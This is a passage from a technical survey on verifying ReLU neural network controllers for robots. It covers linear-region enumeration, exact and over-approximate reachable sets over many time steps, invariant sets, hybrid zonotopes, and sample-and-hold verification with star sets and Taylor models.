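The proof uses the continuity of z. Inside the shared face, a neuron of the first kind has a z that is strictly positive or strictly negative, so z keeps its sign a little way into P′. A neuron of the second kind has z = 0 all along the face. In P′, its z is an affine function that vanishes on the whole face, so it must be a multiple (possibly zero) of a·x − b. Since P′ lies on the far side of the face, the half-space points the other way. Vincent and Schwager note that applying the theorem takes only one logical check per neuron, which is fast even for tens of thousands of neurons.

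A later result doesn't replace the theorem for some networks that matter for robots. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows that neighbouring regions always differ in exactly one neuron, under conditions that hold for almost all choices of weights. This guarantee doesn't extend to chains of T copies of one network, because the copies share their weights and such chains make up a vanishingly small part of all networks of that size. A network that represents a whole control loop may also have to carry the state past the controller's layers. A common way to do this uses the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x, and both of these neurons switch at x = 0.

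### Reachable sets from the list of regions

Once RPM has a region and its map, each kind of reachable set takes one more step per region.

The backward set is the easier one. If the target set of outputs is {y : Hy ≤ h}, RPM substitutes Cx + d for y and gets

HCx ≤ h − Hd.

These are linear inequalities in x. Adding them to the region's own half-spaces gives the part of the region that leads into the target. In the example, let the target be the unsafe set [0.9, 1]. The first region gives 0.9 ≤ 4x ≤ 1, or [0.225, 0.25]. The other three give [0.25, 0.275], [0.725, 0.75] and [0.75, 0.775]. The robot will be in the unsafe set after two steps if it starts in [0.225, 0.275] or [0.725, 0.775]. RPM can handle several target sets in one search, but each additional set requires one more intersection per region.

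For the forward set, RPM needs the image of each region {x : Ax ≤ b} under y = Cx + d. If C has an inverse, then x = C⁻¹(y − d), and the image is

{y : AC⁻¹y ≤ b + AC⁻¹d}.

In the example, all four regions have the same image, [0, 1]. An exact forward set often consists of many overlapping pieces like these.

If C has no inverse, RPM can't solve for x. This happens whenever the network has different numbers of inputs and outputs, or when C flattens the region, for instance because a whole layer is off. The program then has to describe the image by projection, eliminating x from the combined conditions y = Cx + d and Ax ≤ b.

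Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard method, removes one variable at a time. Suppose the region is the unit square and the output is y = x₁ + x₂. Substituting x₂ = y − x₁ leaves two lower bounds on x₁, 0 and y − 1, and two upper bounds, 1 and y. A suitable x₁ exists if every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Two of the four comparisons always hold, and the other two give 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.

The number of comparisons grows very quickly with the number of inequalities. Ten lower and ten upper bounds give 100 new inequalities. If these again divide evenly into lower and upper bounds, eliminating the next variable gives 2,500, and eliminating the one after that gives about 1.6 million. Most are redundant, but the program has to generate them before it can discard them. Vincent and Schwager use block elimination, which removes all the variables together but can also produce very long lists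 of inequalities.

A user can often avoid projection. The centre d, the columns of C as basis vectors and the constraints Ax ≤ b already form a star set that describes the region's image. The user can check whether this image intersects an unsafe polytope by solving a linear program in x. Projection is necessary only when someone wants the output set as inequalities in y.

Vincent and Schwager also found a way to shorten the backward search for some networks. If a network is a homeomorphism, meaning it is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse, the preimage of a connected set is connected. RPM can then start inside the preimage and search only regions next to those where it has already found part of the preimage. On a learned model of an oscillator, this made the computation about fifteen times faster.

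The shortcut would fail on the double tent, which is not a homeomorphism. A search that began in [0.225, 0.275] would never reach [0.725, 0.775]. Vincent and Schwager therefore check a condition on the list of regions before they use the shortcut. For every r, the determinant formed from the first r rows and columns of C must have the same nonzero sign in all regions. The double tent fails this condition because its C alternates between 4 and −4. A chain of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism, so checking the one-step network is enough for any number of steps.

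### What early results are worth

Vincent and Schwager call RPM an anytime algorithm. Each region it completes is final, so a user who interrupts the search still has a correct description of part of the input set. After RPM completes two regions of the double tent, for example, the user knows the exact behaviour on [0, 0.5].

If the search is interrupted, an incomplete backward set of a *goal* is still useful because every state in it leads to the goal. Relying on an incomplete backward set of an *unsafe* set is dangerous, since the search may not have found every state that leads there. In either case, an interrupted search doesn't prove that the whole input set is safe.

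If the network is unsafe, RPM can stop at the first region that contains a violation. If the unsafe set is [0.9, 1] and the search starts at x = 0.1, the first region contains a violation, for example at x = 0.24. The depth-first search in nnenum can also stop early, although Vincent and Schwager present early stopping as an advantage of RPM over all layer-by-layer methods.

RPM also searches outward from its starting point without being guided toward violations, so the time it takes to find one depends on how many regions it happens to visit first. In the ACAS Xu comparison, it found violations in a hundredth of a second on two unsafe networks but took about twice as long as the face-lattice method on two safe ones.

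### How much memory the search needs

RPM needs less memory than a breadth-first layer-by-layer method because it never splits a finished region. It can write the region's half-spaces and map to disk and keep only the activation pattern in memory, to avoid visiting the region again.

For an ACAS Xu network, the pattern is 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. A full description of a region with ten faces takes 60 numbers for its half-spaces and 30 for its map, or 720 bytes in double precision. A million such regions would take about 38 megabytes as patterns and 720 megabytes as full descriptions. The list of patterns still grows with every region, but a depth-first layer-by-layer search doesn't need one, because it cuts the input set into separate parts and so can't reach the same region twice.

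Stargalla and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through all 2^N possible patterns without storing a list of them. It uses linear programs to check whether each pattern belongs to a full-dimensional region. The memory it needs is only polynomial in the size of the network, but with 300 neurons there are 2^300 patterns, too many to check in any practical amount of time.

### The price of each region

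In the worst case, RPM solves one linear program per neuron for every region, so an ACAS Xu network with a million regions could require 300 million linear programs.

A simple test avoids most of this work. The program first encloses the region in a box, which takes two linear programs per input. It then computes a short sum for each half-space to check whether the half-space contains the whole box. If it does, the half-space can't form a face of the region, so it is redundant. Vincent and Schwager report that this test finds up to about 90% of the redundant half-spaces.

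Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, regions have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In their experiments, the average approached this limit quickly as networks grew. With five inputs, an average region therefore has at most ten faces, so about 290 of the 300 half-spaces in an ACAS Xu network are redundant. If the box test removes 90% of those, RPM has to solve about 50 linear programs instead of 300, with about 40 for the remaining half-spaces and ten for the box.

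The measured time per region varies widely. For a learned pendulum model chained over fifty steps, with 600 neurons and two inputs, RPM averaged about 0.03 seconds per region, including the time to compute the images. For the runway network it averaged about 1.7 seconds, even though it ran on a desktop machine for that network and on an old laptop for the pendulum. The face-lattice program of Yang and colleagues took about 0.0015 seconds per piece on a network with 500 neurons and two inputs. The computers differed, so the twentyfold difference between this and the pendulum result is only a rough guide.

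Part of the gap probably comes from the method itself. A layer-by-layer method tests an early neuron once for a large piece, and the result applies to every region later cut from that piece. RPM computes every neuron's half-space again in each region. On the double tent, a layer-by-layer method tests neurons 1 and 2 once each and neurons 3 and 4 once in each of two pieces, for a total of six tests. RPM computes four half-spaces in each of four regions, for a total of sixteen. The difference grows with the number of regions that share the same early-layer results.

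The total time is the cost per region multiplied by the number of regions, and nobody knows the second factor in advance.

### Later enumerators

Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen programs and algorithms that enumerate or count linear regions. Several, including Gaines and Bi's, start in one region and move to its neighbours, as RPM does. Others divide the input space one layer at a time, use mixed-integer programming, or handle networks with skip connections, in which some layers pass their values directly to much later ones. The newest on the list, AffineLens (2026), computes all the regions in a bounded input set.

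Much of this research is about the geometry of networks, not safety. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) treats the regions as points of a graph, with an edge wherever two regions share a face. It estimates the number of faces between two regions by counting the neurons in which their patterns differ. This estimate can be rough. In the double tent, the regions [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1] differ only in neuron 2 but are three faces apart. Gaines and Bi proved that the distance between any two regions is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons. For ACAS Xu, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this limit is about 18 billion, too large to give useful assurance that a violation lies close to the starting point.

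Parallel computing could speed up enumeration, but Vincent and Schwager left a parallel version of RPM for future work. One difficulty is that processors exploring neighbouring regions repeatedly reach regions that others have already found, so they need a shared record of visited patterns. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, avoid this by returning to a layer-by-layer order. Each on/off pattern of the first hidden layer becomes a separate task. For each task, a processor uses a linear program to check whether any input produces the pattern and, if so, finds all the regions that the later layers create there. The tasks never overlap, so the processors don't have to compare results. Some tasks contain far more regions than others, so each processor starts a new task as soon as it finishes its current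 one.

Drammis and colleagues report that they ran their program on larger networks than any in earlier work on region enumeration, and that its running time grew in proportion to the number of regions. Their bound on the total work is about one linear program per neuron for each region, the same as RPM's worst case. Parallelism divides this work among processors without reducing it. A formula they fitted to their own experiments gives a maximum speed-up of about 600 times for layers ten neurons wide.

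Drammis and colleagues designed their program for networks whose first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, such as a narrow network that reads a 784-pixel image. Robot controllers often have more first-layer neurons than inputs. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer. Creating a task for each of the 10^15 conceivable patterns would be infeasible, and at most 2.4 million of them can occur. For such networks, Drammis and colleagues only sketch alternatives, one of which finds the first layer's regions by moving from one region to a neighbouring one.

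That alternative uses reverse search, a method by Avis and Fukuda that is older than RPM. It gives every region except the starting one exactly one "parent" among its neighbours and enters a region only from its parent, so it never enters a region twice and needs no list of visited patterns. A competing method, incremental enumeration, adds the neurons' hyperplanes one at a time and checks which existing pieces each one cuts. The two have the same worst-case bound, but Drammis and colleagues report that incremental enumeration is significantly faster on most test cases. Their comparison covers only single layers, but it agrees with the double tent, where cutting shared pieces took fewer tests than rebuilding each region.

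## What happens when the network is applied at every time step?

A robot that acts ten times a second runs its network 600 times a minute, and each run starts from the state that the previous one produced. To verify T steps, a verifier can join T copies of the one-step network end to end and analyse them as one large network, which is called unrolling. Alternatively, it can compute the reachable set after each step and use it as the input set for the next.

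If the one-step network has N hidden neurons, unrolling it over T steps gives a network with T·N hidden neurons and T times as many layers. The step-by-step computation handles at most N neurons at a time, but the set it carries from step to step may become very complicated.

### The tent over many steps

The tent function, F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) on inputs from 0 to 1, is an extreme case. It has two linear regions, and each further application doubles that number, because each region maps onto the whole interval [0, 1], which the next application splits at 0.5. T applications therefore produce 2^T regions, or 1,024 after ten steps and about 10^15 after fifty.

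The forward reachable set, however, doesn't change. The tent map sends each of its two regions onto [0, 1], so a program that works step by step can merge the two images into one interval and begin the next step with the same input set. It processes 100 pieces over fifty steps.

Merging discards the link between a final state and the state it came from, so the merged set shows that the system can be in the unsafe interval [0.9, 1] after ten steps, but not which starting states lead there. Finding those states takes a backward computation. Merging hardly helps with that, because the preimage of [0.9, 1] over ten steps consists of 512 separate intervals, each about 0.0002 wide, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An exact method that stores each piece separately has to list all 512.

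The tent is chaotic, meaning that small differences between states grow exponentially with time. A stable loop behaves very differently. Dividing the tent by four gives

G(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

whose outputs on [0, 1] lie between 0 and 0.25. From the second step on, the state is always below 0.5, so the second neuron never switches on again. Fifty copies of G have the same two linear regions as one copy.

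Exact merging is easy here because the state is a single number, and a continuous function maps an interval to an interval. With two or more state variables, the union of two polytopes is usually not convex, so the program must either keep a list of polytopes or replace them with a larger convex set and give up exactness. Without merging, a layer-by-layer method does the same work whether it unrolls the network or analyzes one time step at a time, since the output pieces of one copy are the inputs to the next.

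Vincent and Schwager wrote in their conference paper that layer-by-layer methods may become intractable when a network runs in a feedback loop, and they proposed RPM to avoid this. RPM uses less memory on long chains and can stop early if it finds a violation. To prove safety, however, it still has to visit every linear region of the unrolled network, and the number of regions is the same whichever method is used.

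### How over-approximation errors grow

Plain interval arithmetic puts the tent's output in [−2, 2] after one step, although the true set is [0, 1]. Using [−2, 2] as the next input set gives [0, 2] for the first neuron and [0, 1.5] for the second, so the output bound becomes [−6, 4]. After ten steps the bound is [−2046, 1024], while the true set is still [0, 1].

Interval bounds work much better for the stable function G. They are [−0.5, 0.5] after one step, [0, 0.25] after two and [0, 0.125] after three. These bounds are wider than the true sets but shrink along with them.

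A rough rule covers both cases. If one step stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and the method adds a new error of at most ε, then the error e satisfies

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε.

With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.02. With L = 2, it can reach about 10 after ten steps. In practice, ε is not constant, because most methods lose more precision on larger sets.

As the network is applied over more time steps, an exact method still gives the right answer but may need far more time and memory. An over-approximate method that keeps one simple set per step takes about as long for the fiftieth step as for the first, but by then its bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

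### Exact results for unrolled networks

Vincent and Schwager unrolled a learned model of a damped pendulum over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The one-step network has a single hidden layer of 12 neurons, so the unrolled network has 600 neurons. For starting angles between −90° and 90° and velocities between −90 and 90 degrees per second, RPM found 2,781 regions and computed the image of each one, taking 87 seconds in total on a 2013 laptop.

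A single layer of 12 neurons with two inputs has at most 79 regions. If the count had doubled at every step, as it does for the tent, no computer could have listed all the regions. Damping probably explains why it did not, because it draws the trajectories together near the resting position, where few neurons still switch.

All the images lie inside the starting box. Vincent and Schwager conclude that the box is invariant over increments of fifty steps, so a trajectory that starts in the box is back in it at steps 50, 100, 150 and so on. It may leave the box in between, as a real pendulum does immediately if it starts at 90° and is still swinging outward. The same list of regions could also be used to check the intermediate steps, because the activation pattern of the whole chain also fixes the affine map of every shorter chain.

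Computing the backward set revealed an error in the model. Vincent and Schwager asked which starting states end within 5° of the resting position, at no more than 2° per second, after fifty steps. The set contained only states with positive angles. A real pendulum is symmetric, so the mirror image of each state should also have been in the set. This asymmetry could easily have gone unnoticed in a handful of simulated trajectories.

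Yang and colleagues compared their face-lattice program with NNV and Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode on four larger unrolled networks, N11 to N14. Each network has three inputs and combines a controller with a model of the plant, the system it controls. All three tools could run in parallel, with a limit of ten hours per task.

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Output sets | Face lattice | NNV | Marabou |
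|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N11 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 449 s | 1,824 s | timed out |
| N12 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 837 s | 1,690 s | timed out |
| N13 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 20,033 s | timed out | timed out |
| N14 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 13,991 s | timed out | timed out |

The tasks must differ in something besides length, so the fourth column does not show how one system grows over time. Adding steps to a network can only cut its existing regions further, so on a fixed input set their number could not fall from 462,833 to 236,062.

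The time per output set is more regular. For the face-lattice program, it rises from about 18 milliseconds on N11 to 33, 43 and 59 on the others, roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. The added time from depth alone is therefore manageable, and the long running times on N13 and N14 come mostly from the number of sets. Marabou finished none of the four networks, although it only had to determine whether an unsafe output existed. Yang and colleagues ran it with default settings in their ACAS Xu tests and noted that its speed depends heavily on how it divides the input set, so a better configuration might have helped here too.

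### Guarantees for all time

A proof for fifty steps doesn't cover the fifty-first, so for a robot with no fixed stopping time, an engineer would prefer a guarantee that holds for any number of steps. Exact reachable sets can provide one.

An invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory leaves after entering. Proving that a set S is invariant requires analyzing only one time step, because if F maps every state in S back into S, every later state is in S too. For example, checking the two linear pieces of the tent map shows that it maps the interval [0, 1] onto itself, so the interval is invariant. The hard part is finding an invariant set that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones.

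Engineers often also want the robot to settle at one state. A fixed point is a state that F maps to itself, and it is stable if nearby states converge to it. A region of attraction is a set of states that all converge to a given stable fixed point. To find fixed points, Vincent and Schwager solve Cx + d = x in each linear region, where Cx + d is the region's affine map. A solution is a fixed point of F if it lies inside that region, and it is stable if all eigenvalues of C have magnitude below 1. For the tent, the right-hand region gives 2 − 2x = x, so x = 2/3 is a fixed point, but it is unstable because C = −2, and a system that starts near 2/3 moves away from it.

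Once they have a stable fixed point, Vincent and Schwager compute a small polytope around it that is invariant and a region of attraction. Finding this polytope is a standard problem because the system is affine near the fixed point. They then compute the polytope's preimage. Every state in the preimage enters the polytope after one step and converges from there, so the preimage is a larger region of attraction. Each further step back enlarges the region or leaves it unchanged, and the user can stop after any step and have a valid region of attraction.

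Vincent and Schwager tested RPM on a learned van der Pol oscillator run backward in time. States inside a certain closed orbit spiral in to the origin, so the true region of attraction is known, and it isn't convex. The one-step network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 248 linear regions. Ten copies in sequence have 33,946 regions, which RPM took 16 minutes to explore on the 2013 laptop. Because the network is a homeomorphism, RPM could also use its shortcut for connected preimages, which reduced the search to 2,735 regions and one minute. As Vincent and Schwager continued to thirty steps, the computed region got closer to the true one.

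The number of regions grew 137-fold between one step and ten. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate for random networks, which grows with the square of the number of neurons when there are two inputs, would give a factor of 100, and doubling at every step would give 512. These two counts are too few to extrapolate from. Fifty steps would produce about a million regions if the growth follows a power of T, and about 10^14 if it is exponential.

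A system with a free input, such as a motor torque, can have a control invariant set, which is a set of states from each of which some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. Vincent and Schwager computed one for a neural network model of a motor-driven pendulum. The network has 217 regions over angle, velocity and torque, which they passed to MPT3, a Matlab toolbox for piecewise-affine systems. MPT3 starts with all permitted states, removes those from which no permitted torque keeps the pendulum within the remaining set, and repeats until the set stops changing. The computation took 61 steps and ten hours on a desktop with two Xeon processors.

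The result consists of 958 polyhedra in three separate groups. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.8 newton-metres on this pendulum, but the motor can exert only 5, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 31° of upright or of hanging straight down. The upper states form one group. The lower states form two, left and right, because the pendulum in this model cannot pass through its lowest position. A method restricted to ellipsoids or other convex sets could not have represented this shape.

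Some papers use the same terms for weaker guarantees. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) defines a certified region of attraction as a set of starting states from which the computed bounds stay in the safe set for K steps and lie in the goal set at step K. This is useful for a robot that has finished its task by step K, but it doesn't show that the robot stays at the goal.

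### Bounding many steps in one go

Unrolling can also help over-approximate methods, for a different reason. Suppose a loop rotates its two-component state by 45° at each step, starting from the square where both components are between −1 and 1. After one step the square is tilted, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the original. If the verifier keeps only this box at each step, the width doubles every two steps. After eight steps the state has made one full turn, so the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. A verifier that first combines the eight rotations into one map gets the square exactly.

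In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) call these two procedures recursive and one-shot analysis. They prove that the one-shot bound is at least as tight as the recursive bound for a large class of verifiers, which they call separable. A separable verifier replaces each operation in the network with constraints, then optimises the output subject to all of them. Constraints for different operations share no auxiliary variables. The class includes backward bound propagation, all complete verifiers for ReLU networks, and methods that use the full triangle around each ReLU's graph.

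The proof shows that the recursive procedure optimises over a larger set than the one-shot procedure, so it can't get a tighter bound, provided that both use the same constraints for each neuron. Any combination of neuron values that satisfies the one-shot constraints has intermediate states within the bounds that the recursive procedure computed for those steps, so the recursive procedure allows it too. The recursive procedure also allows combinations in which the state at some step lies inside the computed box but can't be reached from any permitted starting state.

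The theorem's conclusion can fail for forward bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from the input towards the output and is not known to be separable, so unrolling does not improve every tool. Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate a Rayleigh–Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables. With forward propagation, the one-shot bounds were looser than the recursive ones after only two steps. With backward propagation, the one-shot bounds were tighter, as the theorem requires.

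The one-shot procedure also takes more computation. To bound every step from 1 to 50 from scratch, it analyses networks of one copy, two copies and so on up to fifty, which adds up to 1,275 copies instead of 50. The unrolled network also needs a separate input for the disturbance at each step, so a system with two state variables and one disturbance has 52 inputs after fifty steps. Bound propagation can handle that many inputs, but exact methods that list the network's linear regions can't, because the number of regions may grow like the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs.

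A compromise is to unroll a few steps at a time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* describes bounds over blocks of any length between one step and the full horizon. Longer blocks give tighter bounds but take more computation.

### Smaller boxes and better shapes

Most over-approximate methods remain recursive and try to lose less precision at each step. According to *ReachLipBnB* (2022), exact sets take too much computation even for simple systems, and almost all approaches bound the set after each step and start the next step from that bound. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021), Everett and colleagues report that the fast methods gave bounds too loose to verify useful properties, while the tighter ones were too slow to run on a robot during operation. To close this gap, they formulated the problem as a convex optimisation and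 combined it with partitioning of the input set.

Partitioning cuts the input set into cells and bounds each cell separately. With ten equal cells, plain intervals put the tent's first output in [−0.2, 1.2] instead of [−2, 2]. Cells of the same width give [−0.6, 1.2] for both the second and third steps, so the bound has stopped growing. Without partitioning, it would have been [−14, 8] by the third step.

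This last result shows that every state in [−0.6, 1.2] has its next state in the same interval. The interval is invariant, so a system that starts in [0, 1] will never go above 1.2. A crude over-approximation can thus prove a property for all time, not just for three steps, as long as the computed bound falls inside the set it started from. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) also uses boxes to build control invariant sets. It propagates lower and upper bounds on state and input through the layers and proves that the resulting box contains every possible next state.

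The computation needed for partitioning grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten intervals per variable make 100 cells for two variables and 100,000 for five, so it is better to split only where the bounds are loose. *ReachLipBnB* does this with branch and bound, and limits the output on each part with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

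Another option is to change the shape of the sets. In the rotating example, a box tilted by 45° would have fit the turned square exactly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, choose new directions for the polytope's faces at every time step. They derive these directions from the weight matrices and the shape of the activation functions, then use branch and bound to place each face as close to the true set as possible. This reduces the error from storing a tilted set in an upright box, but it can't remove the error from enclosing a non-convex set in a convex one.

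### Hybrid zonotopes and backward sets

Some recent methods store non-convex sets compactly as hybrid zonotopes. A zonotope, like a star set, is written as a centre plus weighted vectors, with each weight between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds vectors whose weights must be either −1 or 1, and linear equations that the weights must satisfy. Each choice of the two-valued weights selects one polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with b of them can describe a union of up to 2^b polytopes. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) computes exact forward sets in this form for a ReLU controller and a plant with linear dynamics. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) handles the same kind of system but stores the set as a list of separate polytopes.

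The saving in space can be large. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculate that each undecided neuron adds one two-valued weight, four continuous weights and three equations. The tent on [0, 1] has one undecided neuron per step, so fifty steps would need fifty two-valued weights to describe about 10^15 regions, if the bounds on each neuron are tight enough.

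Checking a property of the set can still take exponential time. To find out whether the set overlaps an unsafe set, the verifier solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only two values. In the worst case, the solver here has to try all 2^50 combinations of those values. Good solvers can usually rule out many combinations at once, so the representation is still useful, but its small size doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

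The same representation also works backward. Zhang and Xu build a set of pairs, each consisting of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. They get the forward set by keeping the pairs that start in the initial set and collecting their states at step t. They get the backward set by keeping the pairs that end in the target and collecting their starting states. For one step of the tent, the pairs form the tent's graph, and keeping only the points with heights between 0.9 and 1 leaves the inputs from 0.45 to 0.55.

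An earlier paper, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023), computes exact backward sets for feedforward controllers. It gives a closed formula for one step back and a mixed-integer program that decides whether trajectories avoid the unsafe set over a finite time. For plants with nonlinear dynamics, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) instead computes sets that contain the true backward set. This is safe when the target is unsafe, because the computed sets include every state that leads to it.

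Reaching a goal requires an underestimate of the backward set rather than an overestimate. *Goal Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems* (2025) computes sets that lie inside the true backward set, then uses optimisation to find a sequence of controls that takes the system to the goal.

Zhang and Xu (2026) extend the exact approach to recurrent networks, in which each layer also receives its own output from the previous time step. Because such a network has memory, the visible state alone doesn't determine what happens next, and a verifier that tracked only the set of visible states would lose information. Earlier work often unrolled recurrent networks, but Zhang and Xu avoid this by recording which memory values and states can occur together.

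The example is a pair of carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables and time steps of a tenth of a second. One recurrent network with four memory units represents the carts, and another with eight represents the controller. The number of undecided neurons grows from 3 at step 2 to 5, 6 and 9 at steps 3, 4 and 5. The method avoids building an unrolled network, but the description of the set still grows with the horizon.

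To limit this growth, the user can cap the number of two-valued weights. The method then ranks all undecided neurons, across all layers and time steps, by the area of the triangle that would replace each neuron's exact graph. It keeps the exact graph for those with the largest triangles and uses the triangle for the rest. With a limit of nine, the sets in the cart example are exact, and with a limit of two they are visibly larger. Zhang and Xu report no running times, and five steps of a 12-unit system are far fewer than a full manoeuvre would need, so it is still unclear how large a problem the method can handle in practice.

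Forward analysis is usually preferable for proving safety because it starts from the initial set, which is normally much smaller than the whole space of permitted states. A backward computation has to start with a domain large enough to contain every state of interest, and a larger domain leaves more neurons undecided. Backward sets become more useful once safety has failed, because they contain every starting state that leads to the violation.

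### Choosing between the routes

Vincent and Schwager used both routes. They unrolled the networks for the small pendulum and the oscillator. For their aircraft on a runway, whose loop runs through a camera and has far more regions, they computed the regions of the one-step network once and then worked backward one step at a time, merging the polyhedra into as few as possible after each step. After going back 51 steps, they had 13,805 polyhedra. They didn't time the two routes on the same system, but unrolling makes RPM search for regions again in a network with T times as many neurons, whereas the step-by-step route reuses the one-step list and only intersects it with the current set.

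For a system with two or three state variables and stable dynamics, exact unrolling is practical over dozens of steps, and it also links every final state to its starting states. If the dynamics are chaotic, exact unrolling is practical only over a short horizon. Computing reachable sets forward one step at a time may still work if the set keeps a simple shape, so that a program can merge its pieces. Computing them backward may fail because the exact set can break into exponentially many pieces, as it does for the tent map.

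With more state variables or with disturbances, over-approximation is usually the only computationally feasible method. One-shot bounds suit short horizons, where the unrolled network is still small enough to analyse. Over long horizons, recursive bounds need less computation, and they work best when the loop contracts distances faster than the method adds error. In that case, it makes sense to look for an invariant set before computing hundreds of steps, since one successful check covers them all. Plants that move continuously between the controller's decisions need additional methods, because a robot can be safe at every time step and still hit an obstacle between steps.

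## How are networks that control physical systems verified, and how long does it take?

A quadrotor keeps moving while its controller waits for the next reading. In the usual arrangement, called sample-and-hold, the network reads the state at fixed intervals, for instance every tenth of a second, and the motors hold its last command until the next reading. In between, the state x follows a differential equation

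ẋ = f(x, u),

where ẋ is the rate of change of x and u is the constant command. A verifier for such a loop needs one part that bounds the network's output and another that encloses the solutions of the differential equation.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that most tools share. At each reading, the tool bounds the commands that the network can give over the set of possible states. A differential equation solver then uses these bounds to compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain every state the system can pass through before the next reading. The last set in the flowpipe becomes the set of possible states at that next reading. If no part of the flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set, collisions are ruled out between readings as well as at them.

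All these sets are over-approximations. Exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, even in discrete time. If the flowpipe touches the unsafe set, the tool must return "unknown" unless it finds a real trajectory that violates the property.

### Keeping state and command together

For example, a robot at position x on a line might be controlled through its velocity, so that ẋ = u, by the small network u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). The network always outputs −x, which drives the robot towards 0. If the robot holds each command for half a second, its next position is x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so the starting set [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5].

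If the verifier passes only the range of commands, [−1, 1], to the solver, the solver must allow for x = 1 together with u = 1, even though the network never gives that command at x = 1. The solver therefore returns [−1.5, 1.5], and every further step multiplies the width by 1.5. After ten steps the bound is about ±58, while the true set is about ±0.001. The range of commands was exact for the set the network received at each step, so the whole error comes from ignoring how the command depends on the state.

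According to Wang and colleagues, early tools that combined interval bounds on the network with a separate solver had this problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) avoids it by writing the output of each part of the loop as an affine or polynomial expression in shared symbols, which preserves the dependence between parts.

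### One cycle with star sets

Star sets keep the link too, because the variables α that describe the states also describe the commands. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, used this in the tool NNV for plants that move in discrete steps by a linear rule, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). One cycle goes as follows:

1. Write the current states as a star with centre c, basis vectors V and constraints on α.
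2. Push the star through the controller layer by layer, cutting it wherever a neuron switches. Each resulting piece is a star of commands with centre c̃, basis vectors Ṽ and its own, tighter constraints on the same α.
3. For each piece, form the star of next states, with centre Ac + Bc̃, basis vectors AV + BṼ and the tighter constraints.

In the example, A = 1 and B = 0.5, and the starting star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The network splits this star at α = 0 and gives the command −α on both pieces. The next states are 1·α + 0.5·(−α) = 0.5α, so the two pieces together cover exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

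The number of pieces can grow at every step, so NNV also offers a mode that needs less computation because it keeps a single larger set per step. Tran and colleagues tested the method on an emergency braking system, fitting a linear model to a simulated car and training a network to brake for obstacles. With star sets, they found the whole range of starting conditions for which the car is safe. An older polyhedron-based method, which loses the link, could not prove safety because its errors grew too fast.

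NNV uses CORA, a Matlab tool, to compute the reachable sets of nonlinear plants in continuous time. CORA can also verify the whole loop by itself. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which replace a zonotope's affine map with a polynomial one, so their sides can curve like those of the sets that nonlinear dynamics produce.

### One cycle with a Taylor model

A Taylor model of a function g on a domain is a polynomial p and an interval I such that g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. Wang and colleagues' tool POLAR-Express writes both the state and the command as Taylor models in the same variable, the initial state x₀.

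The tool applies the network's weights and constants directly to the polynomial and the interval. At each neuron, it replaces the activation function with a polynomial and an error interval. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a Taylor expansion cannot be used there. The tool uses a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points. For ReLU on a range that includes 0, this polynomial never falls below the function, and its largest error is its value at 0. The tool lowers the polynomial by half that error and adds an interval that extends the same distance above and below it.

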